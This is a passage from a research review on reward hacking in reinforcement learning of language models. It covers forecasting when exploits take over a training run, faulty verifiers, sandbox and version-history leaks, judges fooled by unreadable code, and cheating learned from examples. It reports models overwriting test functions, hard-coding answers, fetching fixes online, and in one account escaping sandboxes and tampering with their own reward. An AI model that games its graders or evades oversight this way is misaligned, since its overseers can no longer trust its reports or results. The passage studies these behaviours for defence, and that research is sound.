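On both datasets, the policy discovered a bias sooner if the feature tended to appear in good answers. This makes sense because training on the real task makes such a feature more common even without the bonus. Wang and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training, so a team can't quite use it to audit a reward before training. Samples from the untrained policy might give a similar figure if the feature is common enough.

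The two combinations without reward hacking were blessings in the instruction dataset and the fixed layout in the medical dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in these two cases for the policy to discover them in the available time. If so, propensity determines whether the policy finds a bias at all, and the odds ratio affects how soon it does.

A policy seems to exploit a loophole more readily when the model can already produce the rewarded feature. After exploitation began, every feature except the layout became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the layout spread. A team could ask its own model for each feature before training, but the evidence that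 this predicts exploitation comes from a single difficult feature.

### Problems full of loopholes that models didn't use

Whether a policy exploits a loophole depends heavily on its propensity to hack, so it can ignore loopholes that are obvious in the code. This may explain why EleutherAI saw very little hacking when it trained Qwen 3 models on coding problems with deliberately faulty verifiers.

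Some faults were much harder to exploit than others. The easiest verifier skipped all its tests if the program contained a certain comment. One of the hardest let a program change the inputs from which the verifier then computed the expected answers. EleutherAI tried giving the models one attempt or several with feedback, and varied the mixture of faults and the training settings. In the run it shows, the gap between the faulty verifier's reward and a secure verifier's grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself.

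EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise from one exploit to another. That would matter because each faulty verifier had only one of the 26 flaws, as EleutherAI's follow-up explains. For example, a program that ends early with a success code earns nothing from a verifier that looks for a special comment. Unless success with one exploit teaches a model to look for flaws in general, the model has to discover all 26 separately. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the same string could earn reward on most problems.

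In the fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS used new kinds of exploit unprompted much more often than Qwen, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. EleutherAI doesn't report how often the Qwen models produced each exploit before reinforcement learning, so a low starting rate could explain the result even if the models don't differ in how they generalise.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both reliably learned to hack them, and also hacked environments with a different structure that they hadn't trained on. EleutherAI's failure is therefore not evidence that hackable coding problems are generally safe.

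Its follow-up also found that low propensities are hard to measure. About 10,000 attempts by a version of GPT-OSS 20b at the very start of fine-tuning produced only two exploits, each of a different kind. At that rate, a training step with 256 rollouts would contain an average of about 0.05 exploits. Four other kinds, mostly more complicated ones, didn't appear until much later.

To estimate such rates without millions of samples, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in fine-tuning, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000, and any exposure calculated from them would have been far too low as well. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, so starting from a plan to cheat missed them.

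### From judges to test suites

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure only on language-model judges. The same reasoning should apply to reward code that runs tests, but the two factors behave differently there.

A judge may accept "{" on some problems and reject it on others, but a test suite usually accepts a working exploit every time. If a grader has two loopholes that always work, their acceptance rates can't predict which one a policy will exploit, and the choice depends on what the policy tends to write. This would explain a result from the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used. In nearly every exploit, the 3B model changed the target number and the 7B model rewrote the test, although both tricks earned full reward.

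The 7B model had imitated some solutions that cheated by altering the test or making it return True, so it probably learned this exploit from them. A reviewer could have found both loopholes in the puzzle's code, but would have needed samples from each model, or the imitation data, to guess which loophole that model would use.

Exploits that need different code for each task, such as lookup tables, also need a separate exposure score for each task. Zhang's leakiness measure is a similar score for ordinary mistakes.

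Some evidence from rule-based checkers suggests that a similar calculation works. Gupta and Joshi report that in the decimal-arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage. They also describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with such rewards listed the labels instead of finding the rule behind them. That loophole is visible in the checker, and exploiting it takes no unusual skill.

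The closest thing to a forecast for code comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their models have to decide whether a Python function is correct. The reward code pays $b$ for the answer "correct" without checking it, and $r$ for the answer "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the function really fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work a share $p$ of the time before reinforcement learning, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive if

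$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

One of their code models had a $p$ of 0.735. If a valid counterexample and a bluff earn the same reward, the ratio is 0.735, so bluffing has the higher expected reward. Raising the reward for a valid counterexample to 1.5 times that for a bluff brings the ratio to 1.10, which makes honesty the better strategy.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, four versions of a logic task, and a maths task in which the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. In some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest because training improved its honest attempts. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high also caused errors, and at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

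A team can read $b$ and $r$ from the reward code but has to sample the model to find $p$. The rule also assumes that the policy already bluffs fairly often, and Bottman and Oblomkov had fine-tuned their code models to give both answers. The rule therefore predicts whether a familiar loophole will yield more reward than honest work, but not whether a policy will find a rare one.

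## When exploitation takes over a training run

A team that knows which loophole its policy will exploit may still want to know how many training steps it has before the exploit takes over. If that won't happen until step 300, a 200-step run might be acceptable even with the loophole in place. Deng and colleagues try to forecast the onset, the step at which exploits first make up at least half of the rollouts. They collected 325 training runs using 33 *recipes*. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate.

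### Two loopholes in one set of problems

All the runs use medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. In the *overwrite* environment, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but a submission can replace that function with its own. This one earns full reward:

```python
class Solution:
    def maxGoodNumber(self, nums):
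        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

In the *lazy* environment, the prompt contains a few worked examples and an instruction to write the most minimalist code that passes them, which is all the reward code requires.

The reward has the same form in both:

$$r=0.5\,[\text{compiles}]+3\,[\text{passes the full tests or the loophole's check}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A correct solution and an exploit both earn 3.5, while an ordinary wrong program that compiles earns 0.5. Unlike Prime Intellect's bonus word, these exploits earn nothing extra on problems the model can already solve.

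*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the overwrite environment. Wong, Engels and Nanda had published an earlier version of it in 2025. Before training on that version, Qwen3-4B tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. The model still found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only the examples from the prompt.

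The onset of exploitation depends partly on what counts as an exploit. In the overwrite environment, Deng and colleagues count a rollout that solves the problem but defines a test function that would accept wrong answers. They are stricter in the lazy environment, where they count a program only if it passes every example in the prompt and fails every other test.

Other studies define a takeover differently. Wong and colleagues count a model as reward hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers. A batch with 30% exploits, 20% correct answers and 50% other failures meets that definition but hasn't reached the 50% onset. In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues look for the first step at which the gap between the flawed and clean rewards is large and a large share of high-scoring outputs use the shortcut. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds for these two measures and report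 the range of steps and the most common step. Step counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### What moves the onset

When Deng and colleagues kept the reward code and the starting model fixed, the onset of exploitation still changed with the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems. A forecast based on the reward code alone would miss these differences, because it would have to predict the same onset for every training recipe in an environment.

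Exploitation took over earlier when the easy problems came first, a common choice in reinforcement learning, than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with the exploits.

Wong and colleagues compared training on hard and easy problem sets of the same size. Qwen3-4B initially solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Without measures against reward hacking, the model learned to reward hack in all ten runs on the hard set and six of ten on the easy set. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Continuing the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some takeovers rather than just delayed them.

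This is consistent with the result for easy-first training, which uses the same hard problems as any other order but puts them last. Both results fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation occurred only on hard problems.

Chance also has a large effect on when exploitation takes over. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 23.5% on average. When the problems most prone to exploits came last in training, the average difference was 44.5%. Even someone who knew every detail of the recipe could therefore forecast only a range of likely steps for the onset.

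### How far the starting rate sets the timing

One would expect a common exploit to take over sooner than a rare one, and experiments on language-model judges support this. Across 14 cases of exploitation, Lyu and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.84 between a pattern's exposure score and the step at which exploitation began. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

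A simple explanation is that a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before it spreads. If it needs 400, a policy that collects four per step gets there in 100 steps, and one that collects eight per step gets there in 50. In the main experiment, the patterns that took over had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. That range is wide, but exposure differed enough for its relationship with the start of exploitation to be visible.

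Before each of ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues used this relationship to predict when exploitation would begin, and recorded a range of likely steps. In the nine runs where they named the right pattern, exploitation began within that range. In all six runs with only two added patterns, it began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because rewards grew faster than in the runs used for the fit.

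Deng and colleagues, however, found that a policy with a higher rate of exploits before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one with a lower rate. The two findings are compatible. The runs by Lyu and colleagues shared a base model and training settings, and all the exploitation came on hard problems, so the runs differed mainly in exposure. The starting rate is a weaker guide when starting policies also differ in how often they solve the problems, or in how readily an exploit spreads from one problem to the next.

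### How the simulator works

To take these other influences into account, Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack. It ignores the model's parameters and keeps only three probabilities for each training problem: that a rollout is correct, that it is an exploit, or that it is something else. A simulated run goes like this:

1. The team samples the untrained policy on every problem to estimate the three starting probabilities.
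2. The simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws random rollouts from their current probabilities. For a problem with probabilities of 20%, 1% and 79%, 16 rollouts might include three correct answers, no exploits and 13 other failures.
3. It compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group, much as GRPO does.
4. It uses the results to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including problems outside the current batch.
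5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the planned end of training.

A hundred simulated runs give a distribution of onsets. The simulator has to learn only the adjustment in step 4, which has this simplified form:

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the table of probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ contains the sampled rollouts, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens behaviour that the policy already has. The term $\beta$ adds directly to a behaviour's probability, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem can make exploits more likely on another problem where they were very rare. The symbol $\propto$ means that the simulator rescales the three probabilities for each problem to add up to 1.

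The actual program makes this adjustment to the logarithms of the odds. Each problem has an offset $\Delta$ for exploits, which starts at zero and multiplies the odds of an exploit against an "other" rollout by $e^{\Delta}$. Take a problem that starts with 20% correct answers, 0.1% exploits and 79.9% other failures, and leave the offset for correct answers at zero:

| Offset for exploits | Share of exploits |
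|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 7 | 52% |

If the offset grows at a steady rate, the exploit is barely visible for the first half of the climb and then takes over quickly. Real runs often follow this pattern.

The overwrite environment has 992 problems. Learning separately how correct answers and exploits on each problem affect those on every other problem would require nearly four million numbers. The simulator instead gives each problem a few short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences other problems and how strongly it responds to them. It calculates the effects from these lists, smooths the changes over successive steps, and scales them with the learning rate.

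Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, choosing the values that best predicted the observed shares of correct answers, exploits and other rollouts at each step. To forecast runs of the 4B model, they kept the fitted influences and replaced the starting probabilities with those of the larger model. The method therefore assumes that exploits spread between problems in much the same way in a model almost seven times as large.

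### How accurate the forecasts were

They tested the simulator on eight recipes for the 4B model, using none of those runs to fit it. For comparison, they also forecast the median onset of five real runs from the median of five other real runs with the same recipe. These are the average errors, as percentages of the observed median:

| Recipe | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
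| Random order, version 1 | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Exploit-prone problems first | 7.9 | 27.4 |
| Exploit-prone problems last | 18.1 | 44.5 |
| Easy problems first | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3 | 40.3 |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Average | 11.3 | 23.5 |

If the observed median is step 100, an 11.3% error means a forecast of about step 89 or 111. A simulation can estimate the median more accurately than five real runs because runs vary so much that five give only a rough estimate, while the simulator can generate as many as needed.

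The zeros in the first row probably come from how the onset is recorded rather than from perfect prediction. A run that never reaches the onset counts as reaching it at the last step, so if neither the real nor the simulated runs reached it, both have the same median. Without that row, the averages are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so the simulator still has a clear advantage.

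The simulator also ranked the recipes from early to late onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the real runs. With only eight recipes, a few changes in rank could move either figure considerably.

It was barely better at forecasting unusually early takeovers. The two methods scored almost equally (0.079 and 0.083, where lower is better) at forecasting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset, on a measure that penalises late forecasts more heavily. A cautious team would probably care more about this early step than about the median, since half of all runs reach the onset before the median.

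Most of this evidence comes from the overwrite loophole. For the lazy loophole, Deng and colleagues fit the simulator to five small runs, then compare simulated and real runs for a single recipe.

### Changing the order to delay the takeover

Forecasts like these could help a team choose between recipes. Deng and colleagues designed several orderings of the same training problems, picked four that did well in simulation, and trained the 4B model with each. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings, which would move an onset at step 100 to about step 197.

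The chosen orders delayed the onset without reducing real skill. Before the onset, the share of correct answers without exploits was 4.7% higher in relative terms, which would raise a share of 20% to about 21%.

The simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders. But Deng and colleagues didn't train with the designs that the simulator ranked lower, so the 96.6% doesn't show how much the simulator helped beyond designing orders with reward hacking in mind. The loophole also remained open, so a longer run could still reach the onset.

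The fitted influences can also show which problems exploits are likely to spread from. In the lazy environment, the top-ranked problem was the grid-colouring task whose exploit stored answers for three grid sizes. Frequency alone would have been misleading there, because ordinary wrong solutions were more common than clear hard-coding among early programs that passed only the visible examples, but the hard-coding eventually dominated.

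Zhang saw no such growth in his MBPP runs, where ordinary mistakes made up roughly the same share of the rewarded programs throughout. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since those in the lazy environment call for minimal code that passes the examples. The models and problems also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### What the simulator needs

The simulator can't discover a loophole. It learns from counts of exploits and correct answers, so someone must already know about the exploit and be able to detect it in every rollout. For the two LeetCode loopholes, detection relies on a full set of tests with dozens of cases per problem.

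A team with such tests could often repair the reward code instead. It could run the full tests in the lazy environment and stop submissions from replacing the test function in the overwrite environment. Deng and colleagues argue that keeping up with repairs gets harder as training environments grow more complex. They also warn that if a team penalises every exploit its detector catches, the model may learn to hide its exploits from the detector. Using the detector only to plan the run avoids training the model to evade it.

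The forecast also requires reference runs on the same collection of problems, because the influences are fitted to particular problems and the simulator has none for a new one. The ten small runs took about 133 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the 4B model. Together they used less compute than three of the 4B runs that the team wants to avoid, and they can be reused for many recipes.

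Estimating the starting probabilities takes more work than this comparison suggests. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of the 992 overwrite problems, about a million in total. That is as many rollouts as about 20 average runs of the 4B model at the default settings, although sampling takes less compute than training because it involves no updates. The team has to do this sampling only once for each starting model.

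Even a thousand samples may contain no exploits for some problems. The simulator then uses a small positive probability in place of zero. Setting it to one in a million instead of one in 10,000 raises the offset needed for a takeover by 4.6, so the forecast could depend on an unmeasured value.

### Estimating exploits that are too rare to count

EleutherAI estimated very low exploit rates with a form of *importance sampling*, in which they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and then corrected the estimate for this.

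The researchers first fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on exploits without any reasoning. When they then let the donor reason before answering, its reasoning often led towards an exploit. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish the answer. The estimated exploit rate for one problem is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

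where $m$ is the number of attempts and $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening is $y_i$, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write it unaided, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the donor would. If the donor writes an opening a thousand times as often as the original model does, an exploit that follows it counts as only a thousandth of an exploit.

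The method works in principle, but with a limited number of samples it can miss the openings that lead to most exploits. Suppose one in a million of the model's answers opens with a plan to cheat, and half of those plans succeed. Suppose also that half of all its answers open with ordinary reasoning that leads to an exploit 0.06% of the time. The true exploit rate is then about 300 per million, nearly all from ordinary reasoning. If almost all the openings the donor writes are plans to cheat, the estimate will usually be about 0.5 per million, or 600 times too low.

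EleutherAI compared its estimates with rates measured directly from about 20,000 attempts. This table gives exploits per million attempts for successive saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Estimated | Measured |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

The last estimate is more than one exploit per attempt, which is impossible. It is that high because a few attempts had very large weights. By the time the estimates came near the true rate, exploits were common enough to count directly.

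### Why the early exploits looked accidental

A word search suggests that early exploits mostly came from ordinary reasoning. EleutherAI looked for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in the reasoning behind successful exploits. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such words in their reasoning, compared with only 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44.

A model could accidentally exploit the verifier that skips its tests when it finds a certain comment. If the model copied the comment from a hint in the problem description, it would pass without any plan to cheat. The remaining exploits weren't simply ordinary bugs, because EleutherAI had already excluded the two kinds that most often came from poor code, such as programs that fail on untested cases.

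The pattern suggests that monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of cheating would give a late warning. Words suggesting cheating didn't appear in most of the exploits until checkpoint 44, when the model was already exploiting in 6.6% of its attempts. But a word search can't establish what caused an answer, and a model might plan an exploit without using any of these words.

### Forecasting from the trend

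The individual estimates were poor, but their trend was useful. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the rate for each kind of exploit would later exceed 10%. Of the 16 cases, the six that exceeded 10% all had higher slopes than any of the ten that didn't. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the openings instead of the donor, the predictions were little better than guessing.

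This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. All six positive cases came from a model fine-tuned on exploits, as did two of the ten negative cases. The other eight came from models fine-tuned on unrelated material, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from models that weren't.

The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's earlier attempts at reinforcement learning with Qwen 3 models had produced very little hacking, and it chose fine-tuning partly because it allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. But fine-tuning on exploits gives the model examples of them from the start. The trend might be less regular in reinforcement learning, where much depends on whether a few rollouts happen to find an exploit.

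*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes another early signal, which measures how far a model has internalised the flawed reward. On average, the signal crossed its warning level near step 124, and exploits reached a sustained rate of 25% near step 164. A higher signal predicted more hacking even among checkpoints with similar current rates of exploitation. Forty steps may be enough to stop a run and repair the loophole, but when the warning comes, the team has already run three-quarters of the steps that precede sustained exploitation.

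## Exploits whose cause lies outside the reward code

Forecasts of timing only work for exploits that someone has already found. Even a perfect reading of the reward code would miss some exploits, because their causes lie outside it. The correct patch may be in the *sandbox*, the isolated computer where the model works, or a language model that grades answers may consistently misjudge some of them. A policy may also have learned to cheat from the data it imitated, or from another task in the same run. A team could find many of these causes before training, but only by checking more than the reward code.

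### Answers within the policy's reach

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of faults outside the reward code. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents on 147 *environments*, each a set of tasks with its own tools and grader. They audited the environments before training. During training, they examined the rollouts every one to three days, 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time, and eventually merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments.

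Many of the fixes addressed problems unrelated to reward hacking, such as crashes or tasks that no answer could pass. The table shows the six groups of faults that Zarov and colleagues class as reward hacks. Some environments had more than one. They don't specify what the earlier audit checked, so the last column is inferred from how each fault works.

| Fault | Environments with a fix | What could have found it before the run |
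|---|---:|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal the answer, the rubric or the hidden tests | 60 | Submitting wrong answers and reading everything that comes back |
| The policy can find the solution in the sandbox or online | 14 | Searching the files, the version history and the websites it can reach |
| A program that should be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 | Submitting such a program |
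| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Submitting constant answers |
| A program stores the answers to public tests | 2 | Having a strong model attack the grader |
| The reward pays for the wrong thing, such as the number of tool calls | 11 | Reading the reward formula |

Only the last group is plainly visible in the reward formula. In the first group, the scoring itself may be correct. For example, in SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software-repair tasks, the environment returned a list of the hidden tests and their results after every failed submission. A reader who checks only the score calculation could easily overlook the message returned with the score.

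The version history of a project can also contain the solution. SWE-smith, for example, left each bug it inserted as an uncommitted change. Two ordinary commands in git, the program that records the history, were enough to undo it:

```bash
git diff             # shows what the bug changed
git checkout -- .    # restores the working version
```

In two other collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, the commit history included commits made after the bug report, including the real fix. In 519 of 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding environment, the finished code was on the project's main branch. The earlier audit could have found all of these problems by inspecting a sandbox.

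The exploit that followed the repairs would have been harder to predict. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later commits from OpenSWE, the model downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Turning off the network wasn't always possible because some tasks require downloading software. Even a short list of permitted sites can reveal the answer, since a package registry may offer a later version of the project the model is supposed to repair.

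Some attempts to cheat pay better than others. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team reviewed the behaviour of a coding agent on repair tasks after removing later commits and cutting off the network where tasks didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of its rollouts passed the tests. These are the figures for rollouts with some of the suspect behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of all rollouts | Passed the tests |
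|---|---:|---:|
| Tampering with the grading system | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The low pass rate for tampering doesn't show that tampering is harmless, because the agent may have tried it mainly on tasks it was failing, and the repairs may have blocked some attempts. The Qwen team argues that hardening the initial environment can't fully prevent a policy from looking for solutions elsewhere. Zarov and colleagues had some success with network rules that check every request, but someone has to write those rules for the particular task.

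### Code that doesn't run as written

Reading the reward code can also give false reassurance. One of Zarov and colleagues' tasks was to write a version of Redis, a database server, in Rust. They found a submission whose Rust code simply started a server written in Python.

The grader should have run each submission in a restricted process that prevented this. But the tool that creates the restriction failed in that sandbox, and the grader silently ran the submission without it. A reviewer would have seen the protective step in the code and might have assumed it worked. Testing one cheating submission in the real sandbox would have revealed the failure.

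Another task was to write a C compiler. The sandbox contained the test programs and gcc, an existing C compiler. The designers anticipated that submissions would store the right outputs, so the grader used copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the originals and stored the outputs in its submission, which recognised the altered copies by ignoring variable names and spacing. It matched all 518 copies and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289.

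Someone reading the grader carefully could have predicted this exploit by asking how a submission might undo the alterations. Deeper rewriting of the programs made the stored table miss 98.6% of them, but Zarov and colleagues consider using new programs for every submission the only complete fix.

Whether a constant answer scores well depends on the test data as well as the reward code. In a task to write graphics software, rejecting the input was the expected result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function. A function that rejected everything accounted for about 80% of the score in each of the top three submissions. Those submissions scored 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the best honest submission.

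One remedy is to score yes-or-no answers with Youden's index, the $J$ from the experiments on random errors. A program that rejects everything is right about every invalid input and wrong about every valid one, so $J=1+0-1=0$. Random guessing also has an expected $J$ of 0.

A different formula, in a cryptography task, multiplied the success rates on valid and invalid inputs. This protected against constant answers, which get $1\times0=0$, but not against random guessing, which gets about $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a program guessing at random would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial reference implementation. Anyone reading the formula could have calculated the 0.25 before training.

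A leak can even come from the model's own memory. In a cricket-betting task, the model won 61.8% of its bets, although well-calibrated odds implied it would win 57.5%. The difference is consistent with the model remembering real results from its original training data. Comparing the model's bets with the odds before training it on the task might reveal such a leak, but inspecting the environment can't.

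Zarov and colleagues report that they found many kinds of fault in rollouts before they found them in code review. This supports checking throughout a run, but the 305 fixes don't measure how much the first audit missed, because some were for problems unrelated to cheating and some environments were added after the run began.

### A judge that accepts what it can't follow

A language-model judge has weaknesses that don't appear in the reward code. For example, *Gaia2* reports an exploit, discovered during training, in which complicated code overwhelmed the judge.

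Gaia2's tasks take place on a simulated smartphone. The grader compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions. Ordinary code checks details that must match exactly, and a language model checks free text. In the search tasks, the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the grade depends almost entirely on the language model's verdict on that message.

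In one task, the policy had to identify the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It wrote that it had found the answer, then added nested template commands that appeared to count the events. The message never named anyone, but the judge accepted it until the designers added their style check.

Someone reading the grader could have noticed how much depended on a single judgement, but they would have had to run the judge to find text that fools it. The designers test their grader by changing correct answers in ways that should or shouldn't affect the grade, but they acknowledge that this catches only behaviour they anticipated.

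The grader's verdicts agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 records of agents at work, and 99% of the records the grader accepted were correct. The records came from various models running the benchmark, so they are a poor sample of what a policy might write after many steps of feedback from the same grader.

A better check before the main run would be a short trial training run, or an attacker that keeps adjusting its message until the judge accepts it. During training, a second judge can help detect exploits. In the maths experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and the gap between its verdicts and the training reward exposed the exploitation. This only works if the same exploits don't also fool the second judge.

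### Cheating learned from examples

The arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used had an obvious loophole, because the policy could edit the tests. But some models had seen examples of this exploit before reinforcement learning began, which no one could have learned from reading the reward code.

The examples came from o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the tests, so about 190 cheating solutions remained. The same flawed grader that approved these solutions later rewarded the policy for copying them.

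A further experiment largely confirms that the cheating examples caused the cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to it. Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples, kept the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The model hardly cheated at any point and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. However, the paper's headline claim that 1% contamination is enough doesn't hold for every model, since Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same examples.

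Sampling the policy would have given little warning, so the best check would have been to verify the examples. The puzzle has exact answers, so a separate program can check every example once before training. Comparing the files before and after each solution would also work, because any false pass in this puzzle requires tampering with the problem or the tests. Most coding tasks have no such simple test for cheating, so cleaning their examples would take more work.

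During reinforcement learning, penalties for cheating kept it below 20% and allowed honest performance to recover. Instructions not to change the tests also kept cheating below 20%, but the stricter version of these instructions reduced honest success to zero.

### Habits that spread to other tasks

A policy that learned to cheat on one task can also cheat on another whose reward never reinforced cheating. Deng and colleagues included effects between similar problems in their simulator, but here the new task may look quite different from the old one.

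Khalifa and colleagues trained their models only on the arithmetic puzzle, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. They showed each model up to three tests per exercise and kept the rest hidden. A language model looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

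The exploit used by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also changed, from rewriting the test to hard-coding answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests instead of one specific technique.

The size of the effect is less certain. If puzzle training also made the models worse at ordinary programming, fewer honest solutions would pass, and cheating would make up a larger share of the passes even if it were no more frequent. The monitor's agreement with human reviewers was also only moderate to substantial. But penalising cheating on the puzzle reduced cheating's share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passes on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which supports a connection between cheating on the puzzle and cheating on ordinary programming.

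Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar spread in a production run. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that didn't. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before the behavior appeared, and changed the environments where the model had learned it.

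Someone who audited only the tasks that had no reviewer might have found nothing wrong with them. It helps to examine all the environments in a run together and to watch whether a behaviour that earns reward in one starts to appear in the others. Teams can also test the model regularly on tasks outside the training set, as Khalifa and colleagues did with HumanEval.

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may go on to behave more harmfully in other settings. Khalifa and colleagues summarise work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which Claude models that had learned such cheating later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

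Anthropic also tested the Opus-class model that had learned to reward hack by training on 80 vulnerable production environments. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. It didn't behave as badly before this training. The tests indicate what a model can learn from a badly flawed collection of environments, but they don't show how often this would happen on real systems, because another language model simulated all the results of the tested model's actions.

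### Can a fixed reward stay safe as models improve?

Even after a team has fixed the environment, tested the judge and cleaned the data, the policy will change during training and may learn to use a loophole that was previously too difficult. The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can remain effective for this reason.

The Qwen team argues that the grader has to develop along with the policy, because tests, rubrics and judges only approximate what people want. People often can't state their requirements fully until they see a result that meets the stated ones but is still wrong. Training favours whatever earns reward, including outputs that score well but aren't what people want. As the policy improves, it can produce more of those outputs, so a grader that guided it well at first will eventually fail.

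A grader can fail because the policy exploits it or because the tasks become so easy that nearly every rollout passes. The second problem stops useful learning, but it isn't reward hacking.

The paper cites Skalse and colleagues' theorem and Rice's theorem in support, but neither shows that training must end in exploitation.

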